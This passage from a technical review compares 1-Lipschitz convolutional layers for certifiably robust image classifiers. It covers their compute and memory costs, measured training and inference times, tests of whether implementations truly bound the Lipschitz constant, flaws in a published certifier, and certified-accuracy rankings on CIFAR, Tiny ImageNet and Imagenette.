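| Lip-reg | Yes | Yes, through power iteration | Easily in LiResNet, at zero weights |
| SLL | Yes, applied twice | No | Easily, with a strongly negative bias |
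| Sandwich | No, two matrices per frequency | Yes | Only with a special $A$, $B$ and bias |

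## Training time, inference speed and memory

A layer's input transformation takes more computation as the batch grows, but its parameter transformation takes the same amount for any batch size. Prach and colleagues counted both in multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Their counts cover the forward pass, and including the backward pass, which computes the gradients, would multiply the total by a constant factor.

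### Operation and memory counts

Take a batch of $b$ images with $s\times s$ pixels and $c$ channels, and a $k\times k$ kernel that keeps the number of channels. Three quantities appear throughout:

- $C=bs^2c^2k^2$ is the number of MACs in a plain convolution. At each of the $bs^2$ pixels, every one of $c$ outputs sums over $c$ input channels and $k^2$ kernel positions.
- $M=bs^2c$ is the number of values in the layer's input.
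- $P=c^2k^2$ is the number of weights in a plain kernel.

Lai and colleagues added a row for BRO in the same notation. In the table, $t$ is the number of iterations or series terms, $t'$ is the number of iterations in SOC's norm bound, and $\kappa=n/c$ is BRO's rank as a share of the channels. The memory columns give the number of values that training must store for the backward pass.

| Layer | MACs, inputs | MACs, parameters | Memory, inputs | Memory, parameters |
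|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolution | $C$ | none | $M$ | $P$ |
| AOL | $C$ | $c^3k^4$ | $M$ | $5P$ |
| BCOP | $C$ | $c^3kt+c^3k^3$ | $M$ | $c^2kt+c^2k^3$ |
| Cayley | $bs^2c^2$ | $s^2c^3$ | $2.5M$ | $1.5s^2c^2$ |
| LOT | $bs^2c^2$ | $4s^2c^3t$ | $3M$ | $4s^2c^2t$ |
| BRO | $bs^2c^2$ | $\kappa s^2c^3$ | $2.5M$ | $2s^2c^2$ |
| CPL | $2C$ | $s^2c^2k^2$ | $3M$ | $P+s^2c$ |
| SLL | $2C$ | $c^3k^4$ | $3M$ | $5P$ |
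| SOC | $tC$ | $c^2k^2t'$ | $tM$ | $P$ |

The formulas keep only the leading terms, and many of them ignore constant factors. Most follow directly from how the layers work.

AOL and SLL convolve the kernel with itself. This takes one product of two $c\times c$ matrices, or $c^3$ MACs, for each of the $k^2\cdot k^2$ pairs of kernel positions. The result has $(2k-1)^2$ positions, or about $4P$ values, and the kernel adds another $P$.

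BCOP orthogonalizes $2k-1$ matrices with $t$ iterations each, and then needs on the order of $k^3$ matrix products to assemble the kernel.

Cayley processes about $s^2/2$ frequencies. Each requires an inversion and a product, at about $c^3$ MACs each, for a total of about $s^2c^3$ MACs. Training stores the transformed kernel, the inverse and the product, with $\tfrac12 s^2c^2$ values each. The number of MACs needed to apply the layer to the input doesn't depend on the kernel size $k$, because each frequency always has one $c\times c$ matrix.

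LOT uses a complex-valued Fourier transform and processes all $s^2$ frequencies, with four matrix products per Newton step. BRO processes half the frequencies and inverts a smaller matrix than Cayley. BRO's memory count is higher than Cayley's because it includes a second matrix product. However, the count assumes that every intermediate matrix is $c\times c$. Several are smaller at low rank, so BRO should use less memory than the formula gives.

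For CPL, one step of power iteration takes about as much work as convolving a single image, or $C/b$. SOC convolves the inputs $t$ times, which gives $tC$.

### One layer in numbers

The layers in the first block of Prach and colleagues' size M network take 32×32-pixel inputs with 64 channels and use a 3×3 kernel. For a batch of 256 images, a plain convolution of this shape takes $256\cdot1024\cdot4096\cdot9$, or about 9.7 billion, MACs. The table assumes three iterations for BCOP, ten iterations for LOT, five convolutions for SOC, and a rank of half the number of channels for BRO.

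| Layer | Inputs, billion MACs | Parameters, million MACs | Inputs, million values | Parameters, million values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolution | 9.7 | 0 | 17 | 0.04 |
| AOL | 9.7 | 21 | 17 | 0.2 |
| BCOP | 9.7 | 9 | 17 | 0.15 |
| Cayley | 1.1 | 268 | 42 | 6.3 |
| LOT | 1.1 | 10,737 | 50 | 168 |
| BRO | 1.1 | 134 | 42 | 8.4 |
| CPL | 19.3 | 38 | 50 | 0.1 |
| SLL | 19.3 | 21 | 50 | 0.2 |
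| SOC | 48.3 | under 1 | 84 | 0.04 |

AOL adds 0.2% to the arithmetic of a plain convolution at this layer. LOT needs more arithmetic to transform its parameters than a plain convolution needs to process all 256 images. A batch of 128 would halve the two input columns and leave the parameter columns unchanged, so layers that do a lot of work on their parameters compare less well at smaller batch sizes. LOT also keeps 168 million intermediate values in memory for this one layer, whatever the batch size. They take up 0.67 GB at four bytes each, or twice that if each value is a complex number.

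### How the counts change deeper in the network

Convolutional networks usually double the number of channels each time they halve the resolution. A plain convolution then takes the same number of MACs, because $s^2$ falls to a quarter while $c^2$ grows fourfold. The $s^2c^3$ term in Cayley, LOT and BRO doubles, and the $c^3$ term in AOL, SLL and BCOP grows eightfold because it has no $s^2$ factor. The next table lists the MACs, in billions, for the next three blocks of the example.

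| Image size and channels | Plain convolution | AOL, parameters | BCOP, parameters | Cayley, parameters | LOT, parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32, 64 | 9.7 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 10.7 |
| 16×16, 128 | 9.7 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 21.5 |
| 8×8, 256 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 42.9 |
| 4×4, 512 | 9.7 | 10.9 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 85.9 |

AOL's rescaling takes negligible computation in the first block but more than the convolution in the fourth. With a 3×3 kernel, AOL does more arithmetic on its parameters than Cayley wherever the image is smaller than 9×9, because $k^4=81$ then exceeds the number of pixels, $s^2$. Doubling the width of the whole network multiplies the computation for all of these parameter transformations by eight, but only by four for the convolutions. In CPL and SOC, the input transformations always account for most of the computation, so the total grows with $c^2$, as it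 does for a plain convolution.

### Measured training times

Prach and colleagues timed their networks on an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. They averaged over 100 batches of 256 images and included the forward pass, the backward pass and the parameter update. In the technical appendix, they convert the results into the number of epochs that fit into two hours. The times below are 7,200 seconds divided by that number, which gives seconds per epoch. The last column is the sum of the formulas over the 25 convolutions in the five blocks of the largest network.

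| Layer | XS, 1.6M parameters | S, 6.3M | M, 25M | L, 100M | Trillion MACs per batch at L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 8.6 s | 9.0 s | 14 s | 37 s | 1.6 |
| AOL | 8.6 s | 9.4 s | 20 s | 87 s | 1.3 |
| SLL | 9.8 s | 10 s | 20 s | 91 s | 2.1 |
| SOC | 19 s | 21 s | 36 s | 94 s | 4.0 |
| BCOP | 57 s | 58 s | 77 s | 300 s | 1.2 |
| Cayley | 20 s | 34 s | 103 s | 424 s | 0.4 |
| LOT | 32 s | 106 s | 655 s | out of memory | 13 |

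These are seconds per epoch on CIFAR. (BCOP networks have the same width as the others but fewer parameters.)

At size L, SOC does 2.5 times as many operations as CPL and takes 2.5 times as long. Both spend nearly all their operations on ordinary convolutions of images, which GPU libraries run efficiently. For the other layers, operation counts predict time poorly. Cayley has the fewest operations in the table, fewer even than a plain convolution, yet it takes more than eleven times as long as CPL. A GPU probably handles thousands of matrix inversions much less efficiently than one large convolution. Cayley's arithmetic is also complex-valued, and one complex multiplication can take four real ones, which the count doesn't reflect.

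AOL has fewer operations than CPL at size L but takes more than twice as long. Part of the gap may come from constant factors that the formulas omit. For a 3×3 kernel, the count of $k^4=81$ covers only pairs of kernel positions without padding, but a program that pads the kernel with zeros and computes all 25 output positions does $25\cdot9=225$ multiplications.

BCOP's parameter arithmetic grows eightfold from XS to S, but an epoch takes only one second longer, so most of the time must go into something other than arithmetic. The likely cause is the original code, which assembles the kernel in nested loops, so the GPU runs many small operations one after another.

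Small networks generally leave a GPU partly idle. Prach and colleagues found that the training time of a plain convolutional network grows at most about linearly with its width, although the amount of arithmetic grows with the square of the width. Activations and parameter updates also take time, whichever layer type the network uses. CPL, which has two convolutions per layer, was therefore only slightly slower than a plain network, and SOC, which has five, was only about three times slower.

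On Tiny ImageNet, with the same GPU and batch size, an epoch at size L takes 114 seconds with CPL, 212 with AOL, 225 with SLL, 267 with SOC, 655 with BCOP and 900 with Cayley. The order is the same as on CIFAR. The Imagenette timings in the appendix come from an A40 GPU with 48 GB and batches of 64, and include loading the images, so they are not comparable with those above. On Imagenette, SOC takes 1.9 times as long as AOL at size L (257 seconds and 133 seconds), compared with 1.1 times on CIFAR. Larger images increase the computation needed for SOC's repeated convolutions but not for AOL's rescaling.

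### BRO against SOC and LOT

Lai and colleagues timed BRO on RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 GB. The table gives seconds per epoch for training and, after the slash, for inference. The network is a ten-layer LipConvNet on CIFAR-100 with batches of 512, and BRO's rank is an eighth of the channels. (The original caption mentions both seconds and minutes. Only seconds are plausible, because in minutes the slowest LOT network would have needed six weeks for its 200 epochs.)

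| Initial channels | SOC | LOT | BRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19.2 / 5.3 | 52.7 / 1.4 | 17.3 / 0.9 |
| 48 | 35.4 / 8.7 | 143.0 / 3.0 | 35.2 / 1.1 |
| 64 | 53.1 / 12.4 | 301.8 / 5.8 | 64.4 / 1.6 |

BRO trains three to five times faster than LOT. Compared with SOC, it trains slightly faster at 32 channels, equally fast at 48 and 21% slower at 64, as one would expect when comparing a $c^3$ term with a $c^2$ term. On Tiny ImageNet at 64 channels, BRO takes 355 seconds and SOC 305. At inference, however, BRO is almost eight times faster than SOC in the widest CIFAR network.

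Increasing the rank slows training less than the formula implies. In a BRONet with six backbone layers and 512 channels, an epoch on CIFAR-100 takes 1.57 minutes when the rank is one eighth of the number of channels, 1.92 at a quarter, 2.82 at a half and 3.75 at three quarters. This sixfold increase in rank makes an epoch only 2.4 times as long because much of the computation does not depend on the rank.

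Lai and colleagues also plotted runtime and memory for several image sizes, widths and kernel sizes, and concluded that BRO needs substantially less of both than LOT. These measurements also used batches of 512. Such large batches favor layers like BRO and LOT over SOC, because the parameter transformation runs once per batch.

### Inference speed

Prach and colleagues measured no inference overhead for AOL and BCOP with cached kernels compared with a plain convolution. They suggest these two layers for applications where inference time is crucial.

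CPL and SLL still need two convolutions per layer. SOC needs more computation at inference than in training because its standard implementation uses twelve terms of the series at inference and five in training. In the worked example, twelve convolutions of the batch would take about 116 billion MACs, compared with 9.7 billion for AOL.

Cached Cayley has the same throughput as CPL, although it does far less arithmetic on the inputs by operation count. Prach and colleagues attribute this to the Winograd algorithm, which PyTorch uses for small kernels and which can make a convolution up to 2.5 times faster. LOT is about half as fast as Cayley because of its complex-valued transform.

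Published inference times can depend on whether the code caches the weights. The original Cayley code recomputes them at every inference step. Prach and colleagues corrected this before measuring.

### Training and inference memory

Memory limits network size and batch size. For AOL, CPL, SLL and SOC, most of the training memory holds values that depend on the images, so a smaller batch reduces memory use. In the worked example, SOC stores the most of these values, 84 million, which is five times as many as a plain convolution.

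LOT's memory problem comes from its parameter term, $4s^2c^2t$. This term stays the same when channels double and resolution halves, so each of the 25 convolutions in the size M network stores about 168 million values. Together they take about 17 GB at four bytes per value, or 34 GB if the values are complex. Size L is twice as wide, which raises these figures to 67 and 134 GB before activations. This is why LOT did not fit on the 80 GB GPU at size L, and why a smaller batch would not have made it fit. Prach and colleagues made it fit by cutting the Newton iterations from ten to two, but its accuracy was then no longer competitive. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, LOT also ran out of memory on Tiny ImageNet at 48 channels, where SOC and BRO still trained.

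BCOP and Cayley need much less memory than LOT, but as networks grow, the parameter terms also come to account for most of their memory use. Prach and colleagues found that doubling the width roughly doubles memory use for some of the other layers, which makes them relatively easy to scale up.

Inference has no backward pass, so the program can discard intermediate values. Most layers then store $M+P$ values, like a plain convolution. Cayley stores $M+\tfrac12s^2c^2$ and LOT stores $M+s^2c^2$, because they cache their weights in the frequency domain. For 64 channels and 32×32 images, Cayley's weights take up 2.1 million values, compared with 37,000 for a 3×3 kernel. For 256×256 images, they would take up 134 million.

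### A faster BCOP: adaptive orthogonal convolution

BCOP's computational overhead comes largely from its implementation and could be reduced. Boissin, Mamalet, Fel and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the layer as AOC in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*.

AOC speeds up kernel construction in three ways. It merges two small kernels with a single standard convolution instead of nested loops. It merges many pairs in parallel, so the number of sequential steps grows only with the logarithm of the kernel size. It also cuts the number of Björck-Bowie iterations from the 25 used in earlier work to 12, which its developers found sufficient in tests.

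AOC also supports stride, which means moving the kernel more than one pixel at a time to shrink the image. Most orthogonal layers imitate stride as Cayley networks do, by moving pixels into channels. For a stride of 2, the convolution then has four times as many input channels. Since orthogonalization takes time proportional to the cube of the number of channels, the parameter transformation can become $4^3=64$ times slower. AOC instead combines a BCOP kernel with a second kernel whose size equals the stride. The second kernel's patches do not overlap, so reshaping it into one matrix and orthogonalizing that matrix makes its convolution orthogonal. For example, two 2×2 kernels combine into a 3×3 convolution with stride 2.

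The measurements use a ResNet-34, a standard image network, with 224×224 images. The baseline is the same network with plain convolutions, and each layer's multiple is relative to that baseline at the same batch size.

| Layer | Batch | Training time | Training memory | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 128 | 137 ms | 4.7 GB | 50 ms |
| AOC | 128 | 239 ms (1.75×) | 5.3 GB | 53 ms |
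| BCOP | 128 | 389 ms (2.85×) | 8.6 GB | 62 ms |
| Cayley | 128 | 584 ms (4.27×) | 19.0 GB | 247 ms |
| SOC | 128 | 664 ms (4.86×) | 12.8 GB | 429 ms |
| Plain | 256 | 284 ms | 9.1 GB | 91 ms |
| AOC | 256 | 354 ms (1.25×) | 9.8 GB | 97 ms |
| BCOP | 256 | 624 ms (2.20×) | 13.9 GB | 135 ms |
| Plain | 512 | 550 ms | 17.9 GB | 172 ms |
| AOC | 512 | 622 ms (1.13×) | 18.6 GB | 176 ms |
| BCOP | 512 | 1,116 ms (2.03×) | 24.6 GB | 256 ms |

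AOC adds 102 ms at a batch size of 128, 70 ms at 256 and 72 ms at 512. Because the added time does not grow with the batch, it takes up a smaller share of each training step at larger batch sizes. BCOP's added time grows from 252 ms at 128 to 566 ms at 512, and BCOP is also slower than a plain convolution at inference. Imitated stride may explain both, since it changes the convolution itself as well as the construction of the kernel. BCOP's added time is 2.5 times AOC's at a batch size of 128 and about eight times AOC's at 512, and only the latter is in line with the eightfold reduction that the developers report.

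The older layers also rank differently than on CIFAR. In Prach and colleagues' largest CIFAR network, BCOP takes three times as long as SOC, but here SOC takes 1.7 times as long as BCOP. Image size is probably the main reason. A 224×224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image, which increases SOC's computation on the inputs but not BCOP's computation on the parameters. Speed rankings on CIFAR therefore do not carry over to ImageNet-sized images.

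Faster code can also raise accuracy indirectly by making larger networks practical to train. A 41-million-parameter network built from AOC layers reached 64.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, compared with 58.2% for the original BCOP network, which has 2.6 million parameters. AOC is no more expressive than BCOP, so the gain must come from the larger network and its training.

*Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) describes a PyTorch library that provides AOC and revised versions of AOL, SLL and SOC. It reports a slowdown of about 10% compared with unconstrained convolutions at ImageNet scale, and at most 1.13 times the plain training time with a batch size of 256. In the measurements above, the ratio is 1.25 at a batch size of 256 and falls to 1.13 only at 512. The library may have become faster since those measurements, but the published timings support the 10%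 figure only for large batches.

Orthogonium also changes SOC by combining the series into a single kernel once per parameter update, then applying that kernel to the images. Training then stores one set of outputs instead of one for each term, which leaves room for larger networks and batches. Speed improves less because the combined kernel is large. Five successive 3×3 convolutions reach as far as one 11×11 kernel, which has 121 positions, while the five small kernels have 45 in total. Boissin and colleagues note that convolution libraries are also optimized for small kernels.

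## Testing whether an implemented layer is really 1-Lipschitz

If a layer can stretch distances by a factor slightly above 1, the certified radii will be too large. The certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2\,L$, with $L=1$ for a network assumed to be 1-Lipschitz. If each of 25 layers can stretch a vector by 1% too much, $L$ may be as high as $1.01^{25}=1.28$. A reported radius of 0.170 then guarantees only 0.133, so the image is no longer certified at 36/255 (0.141). Training can make a small violation larger, because larger margins reduce the loss and breaking the constraint is one way to get them. A faulty layer may therefore score higher than a correct one, which makes accuracy rankings unreliable until someone has checked the code.

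Attacking the network is a weak check. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a medium-sized BRO network for CIFAR-10 and found, as expected, that accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy at every radius. At 108/255, accuracy under attack was 62.6% and certified accuracy was 40.4%. Certified accuracy at 72/255 was 55.3%, so if all the radii had been 1.5 times too large, certified accuracy at 108/255 would have come out as 55.3%. That is still below 62.6%, so the attack would not have revealed the error.

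### Two checks on a trained network

Prach and colleagues checked their own networks in two ways. For the first check, they pass a batch of $b$ images through the network and measure how widely the outputs of each layer $l$ spread around their mean $\mu^{(l)}$:

$$V_l=\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}\big\|a_i^{(l)}-\mu^{(l)}\big\|_2^2 .$$

This batch activation variance cannot rise from one layer to the next in a 1-Lipschitz network. If $f$ is the function that turns $a_i^{(l)}$ into $a_i^{(l+1)}$, then

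$$V_{l+1}\;\le\;\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}\big\|f(a_i^{(l)})-f(\mu^{(l)})\big\|_2^2\;\le\;\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}\big\|a_i^{(l)}-\mu^{(l)}\big\|_2^2=V_l .$$

The first inequality holds because the mean of a set of points minimizes the average squared distance to them, so replacing $\mu^{(l+1)}$ with $f(\mu^{(l)})$ cannot lower the sum. The second follows from the 1-Lipschitz property. The check takes one forward pass and also works for nonlinear layers.

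A layer that increases the total variance of a batch is not 1-Lipschitz, but a layer can reduce the variance and still fail to be 1-Lipschitz. For example, a layer that multiplies one coordinate by 1.2 and another by 0.5 stretches some distances by 20%, yet it reduces the total variance by about 15% on a batch that varies equally in both coordinates.

The other check is to run power iteration on each linear layer after training. Each estimate is the factor by which the layer stretches a particular vector, so an estimate clearly above 1 proves that the layer is not 1-Lipschitz. Like the first check, power iteration cannot prove that a layer is 1-Lipschitz, because even when the estimate is 1, the layer may stretch another vector more.

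These checks were enough to expose ECO (Explicitly Constructed Orthogonal convolutions), which defines its weights in the frequency domain and converts them back into a kernel. The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* reports the results for a size S network on CIFAR-10. The variance rose between layers, and power iteration found layers whose norm was not 1. The appendix plots the product of the norms on a scale that runs to $2^{14}$, or about 16,000. Prach and colleagues therefore left ECO out of their comparison. They blame the published implementation, at least in combination with their architecture, so the result doesn't refute ECO's mathematics. (They left out Sandwich for a different reason, vanishing gradients.)

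Boissin and colleagues test the layers in their Orthogonium library more strictly, but on small inputs. They pass images with a single nonzero value through a convolution, collect the outputs as the columns of its full matrix, and compute all the singular values. This is practical for 8×8 images, where the edges make up a large part of the image and padding errors show up easily. The tests accept deviations of $10^{-4}$, or up to $5\cdot10^{-3}$ for some methods. With the looser tolerance, a 25-layer network could reach $L=1.13$. For nonlinear layers, they compute the Jacobian at sample inputs, and for layers with parameters they repeat this after ten optimization steps.

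The tests revealed an error in HouseHolder, an activation that some LipConvNets use instead of MaxMin. Boissin and colleagues report that the original version lacked a factor of $1/\sqrt2$ and was therefore $\sqrt2$-Lipschitz. They trace the error to the 2022 paper that the technical appendix cites for the SOC + CRC network, but it does not seem to have affected that network's score. Fifteen such activations in a row would multiply the margins by about 181, and nearly every correct prediction would be certified at the usual radii. But certified accuracy for SOC + CRC drops steeply between 36/255 and 108/255, much as it does for other networks.

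### Series and iterations that stop early

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, prove that if SOC's skew-symmetric convolution has the Jacobian $J$, cutting the series off after $k$ terms leaves an error of at most

$$\frac{\|J\|_2^k}{k!}.$$

Singla and Feizi keep six terms in training and twelve at evaluation, counting the unchanged input as the first. (Prach and colleagues give the training figure as five, which is the number of convolutions.) For a 3×3 kernel, the original rescaling guarantees only $\|J\|_2\le2.1$, rather than the norm of 1 that Prach and colleagues describe. The largest norm that Singla and Feizi measured in their trained networks was just under 1.8.

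At evaluation, the truncation error is at most $1.8^{12}/12!$, or 0.0000024, per layer. Using the guaranteed limit of 2.1 instead of 1.8 raises this to 0.000015, which adds up to less than 0.1% over 40 layers. The truncated series can in principle break the 1-Lipschitz bound, as Lai and colleagues warn, citing earlier work by Béthune and colleagues, but the excess is far too small to affect a published score.

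The six-term series used in training is less accurate. The eigenvalues of $J$ are imaginary numbers $i\theta$, and the truncated series multiplies the length of the corresponding vectors by

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{\theta^6}{360}-\frac{\theta^8}{960}+\frac{\theta^{10}}{14400}} .$$

For $\theta$ up to 2.1, this peaks at 1.0047 near $\theta=1.6$. Over 25 layers, $L$ could grow to 1.13, so anyone who forgets to switch to twelve terms before certifying could report radii up to 13% too large.

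In their SOC paper, Singla and Feizi assume zero padding unless they state otherwise, and in their proof they write the convolution as a sum of shifts that drop pixels at the edge. The paper therefore does not support Boissin and colleagues' further objection that SOC's proofs assume circular padding while its code pads with zeros.

BCOP also stops an iterative algorithm before it converges. According to the technical appendix, three Björck-Bowie steps are often enough in training, and 15 are typical for inference. Singla and Feizi object that BCOP does not guarantee a bound on the resulting error. However, the certificate should remain valid, although the layer may lose some orthogonality. After the initial rescaling, each step moves the singular values towards 1 without overshooting. An unfinished projection $\Pi$ therefore has eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Along each eigenvector of $\Pi$,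 the kernel that combines $\Pi$ with $I-\Pi$ takes a weighted average of two neighbouring pixels, which cannot increase distances.

LOT is harder to judge. Lai and colleagues measured the condition number of its weight matrices in the frequency domain. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, and it equals 1 for an orthogonal matrix. With a standard random initialization, it was still above 1 after 50 Newton steps, five times as many as recommended. The same was true after a few epochs of training. They also saw the Newton iteration fail on ill-conditioned weights in 64-bit precision.

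These results prove that LOT can lose its orthogonality, but not that it breaks the 1-Lipschitz bound. In exact arithmetic, Newton's method changes each singular value $q$ of LOT's weights to $q(3-q^2)/2$, the same rule as in the Björck-Bowie iteration. Small values grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step, so ten steps raise 0.001 to only 0.058. A layer with such a value is far from orthogonal but still 1-Lipschitz. Starting values above $\sqrt5$ grow without limit, so the certificate fails. Slow convergence alone probably doesn't explain Lai and colleagues' result, since 50 exact steps would be enough even for a starting value of $10^{-8}$. The more likely causes are rounding errors or starting values that are too large, and either could push the norm above 1. Checking the bound requires measuring the largest singular value, because the condition number stays the same when all singular values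 double.

Cayley and BRO have no series or iteration to cut short. Only rounding errors remain, mainly from the matrix inverses.

### Estimating the norm from below or from above

CPL and Lip-reg depend on power iteration for the certificate itself. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so the reported radius is too large. For Lip-reg, norms that are 1% too low in every layer make $L$ too small by 1% per layer. CPL is more sensitive because it divides by the square of the norm. If the estimate is 1% too low, the layer can multiply the most stretched direction by $1-2/0.99^2=-1.04$ instead of $-1$, an excess of 4%. The 100 iterations on the finished network should make the error much smaller. But no number of iterations turns the estimate into an upper bound, and power iteration may never find the most stretched direction if the starting vector is perpendicular to it.

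Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts with $M_0=M$ and repeatedly computes $M_{i+1}=M_i^\top M_i$, which squares every singular value. After $n$ steps, the estimate is

$$\|M\|_2\;\le\;\|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It equals the square root of the sum of all squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest one. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum, and the bound becomes tight. For the example matrix $P$, whose norm is 1.6180, the first three bounds are 1.732, 1.627 and 1.6181.

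Stopping Gram iteration early makes the certificates smaller than necessary, but they remain valid. Each step takes more computation than a step of power iteration because it multiplies matrices together rather than a matrix by a vector. Convolutions need a special version because their full matrices are very large. Boissin and colleagues use methods by Delattre and colleagues that give upper bounds for convolutions with different types of padding.

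### A formally verified certifier

Code can compute a bound incorrectly even when the mathematics behind it is correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) describe a certifier they wrote in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. The certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and it tracks the error whenever it shortens a number. They also found three flaws in the reference code of GloRo, which certifies with a product of estimated norms.

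The most striking flaw is in the power iteration. After each step, the code rescales the vector to length 1, adding $10^{-9}$ to the length it divides by to avoid dividing by zero. In a layer with very small weights, the vector's length can be smaller than this constant. The vector and the estimated norm then shrink at every step. A similar constant in a denominator caused the error in SLL.

To exploit the flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the MNIST handwritten digits to 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel out, so the network still computed essentially the same function. But the GloRo code now reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

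Another flaw is that when all class scores are equal, the code certifies the prediction at any radius, although the image lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an image, and this search succeeded on all three datasets Tobler and colleagues tried. The remaining flaw is that with weights around $10^{-38}$, floating-point arithmetic rounds the computed Lipschitz constant to zero, and the code certifies everything.

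These examples involve manipulated weights or inputs. For networks trained in the normal way, Tobler and colleagues compared the verified certifier with the GloRo code on the same weights:

| Dataset | Radius | Time to compute the bounds | Certified accuracy, verified | Difference from GloRo code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.40% | −0.01 points |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 79.54% | −0.03 points |
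| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 19 hours | 35.95% | −0.22 points |

The verified figure is a lower bound and may be slightly too low, so the GloRo code overstated certified accuracy by at most the difference in the last column. After this one-time computation on a laptop, certifying a prediction takes about 8 milliseconds.

The certifier handles only dense ReLU networks without bias terms, and its CIFAR-10 network reaches just 57.7% clean accuracy. The proof also assumes exact real arithmetic, while the actual network rounds.

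### Which rankings an error could change

The certified accuracy of the BRO network that Lai and colleagues attacked falls from 81.1% at radius zero to 69.9% at 36/255 and 55.3% at 72/255. At that rate, overstating the radii by 1% would add roughly 0.13 percentage points to the reported certified accuracy near 36/255.

In Prach and colleagues' 24-hour CIFAR-10 runs, the best SOC network is 1.1 points ahead of the best CPL network. At that rate, SOC's radii would have to be about 8% too large to explain this lead. Truncating the series after twelve terms cannot cause an error that large, but certifying with the series used in training could. Smaller errors could change the ranking where networks are closer together. AOL and BCOP tie at 61.5% on CIFAR-10, and the best SOC and AOL networks are 0.2 points apart on Tiny ImageNet.

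CPL is the layer most sensitive to a small error in its norm estimate. In the worst case, underestimating every norm by 0.08% would inflate the certified radii of a 25-layer network by 8%. Correcting such an error could only lower CPL's scores, so CPL could fall below layers it now beats but could not overtake SOC.

For SLL, the 1-Lipschitz bound depends on where the code adds its small constant. Prach and colleagues added $10^{-6}$ when dividing in the rescaling step. Adding it to the finished row sum $T_{ii}$ is safe because it only shrinks the weights, but adding it to $q_i$ inside the ratio would repeat the original error. The appendix's description fits the safe version better.

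Apart from the SLL erratum, there are few measurements of the effect on certified accuracy. The 0.22-point effect reported by Tobler and colleagues suggests that well-converged power iteration does little harm, but their networks are dense and far less accurate than the convolutional ones in the rankings. For CPL and LiResNet, comparing the results with those from a guaranteed upper bound on the same trained weights would settle the question without retraining.

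## Certified accuracy when every layer gets the same training time

Prach and colleagues trained seven layer types (AOL, BCOP, Cayley, CPL, LOT, SLL and SOC) in the same network for the same number of GPU hours. The differences in certified accuracy therefore can't come from model size, loss or training data, which can explain differences between published scores. The remaining possible causes are the layer itself, the number of epochs its speed allows, how well it was tuned, and chance.

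### The shared network and training recipe

The network is a plain convolutional network without skip connections or batch normalization. It pads the three colour channels with zeros to reach a width $w$ and applies a 1×1 convolution. Five blocks follow, each with five convolutions and a MaxMin activation after each one. At the end of a block, the network discards half the channels and moves each 2×2 patch of pixels into channels, so each block halves the resolution and doubles the number of channels. The first four blocks use 3×3 kernels and the fifth uses 1×1 kernels. A final linear layer produces $32w$ numbers, and the network keeps one per class as its scores.

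Prach and colleagues gave every convolution as many output channels as input channels to make the network less dependent on how each layer initializes its weights. Widths of 16, 32, 64 and 128 give the sizes XS, S, M and L, with about 1.6, 6.3, 25 and 100 million parameters. For Tiny ImageNet they added a block and halved the width. For Imagenette they used eight blocks, with initial widths of 4, 8 and 16 for sizes S, M and L.

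All networks use the loss that Prach and Lampert introduced with AOL. Its offset is $2\sqrt2\cdot 36/255$, or about 0.40, which is twice the margin that certification at 36/255 requires. The optimizer is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum 0.9, and the learning rate rises and then falls over the run. Prach and colleagues measured how long an epoch takes for each layer and size, calculated how many epochs fit into 2, 10 and 24 hours, and trained for that many, so the 2-hour results come from complete runs rather than snapshots of longer ones.

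Prach and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each combination of layer, size and dataset. They drew 16 random pairs of values (12 on Imagenette), with learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1, and trained with each pair for two hours. They kept the pair with the highest certified accuracy on a held-out tenth of the training images and reused it for the longer training runs.

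### Results after 24 hours

The table gives each layer's best certified accuracy, in percent, at radius 36/255, and the network size that achieved it. The captions in the technical appendix misprint the radius as 36/355. The appendix has no 24-hour result for LOT on Imagenette, so that number comes from Prach's doctoral thesis, *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (2025), which includes the comparison as a chapter.

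| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | **66.3** (M) | **34.9** (M) | 21.2 (M) | 78.4 (M) |
| CPL | 65.2 (L) | 33.2 (M) | 20.3 (M) | **82.4** (M) |
| LOT | 64.6 (S) | 32.5 (S) | **21.9** (S) | 79.6 (S) |
| SLL | 62.8 (M) | 30.5 (S) | 18.8 (L) | 78.0 (M) |
| AOL | 61.5 (L) | 31.4 (M) | 21.0 (M) | 79.9 (M) |
| BCOP | 61.5 (L) | 31.2 (M) | 17.2 (M) | 80.1 (M) |
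| Cayley | 61.1 (S) | 30.5 (S, M) | 19.5 (S) | 75.8 (S) |

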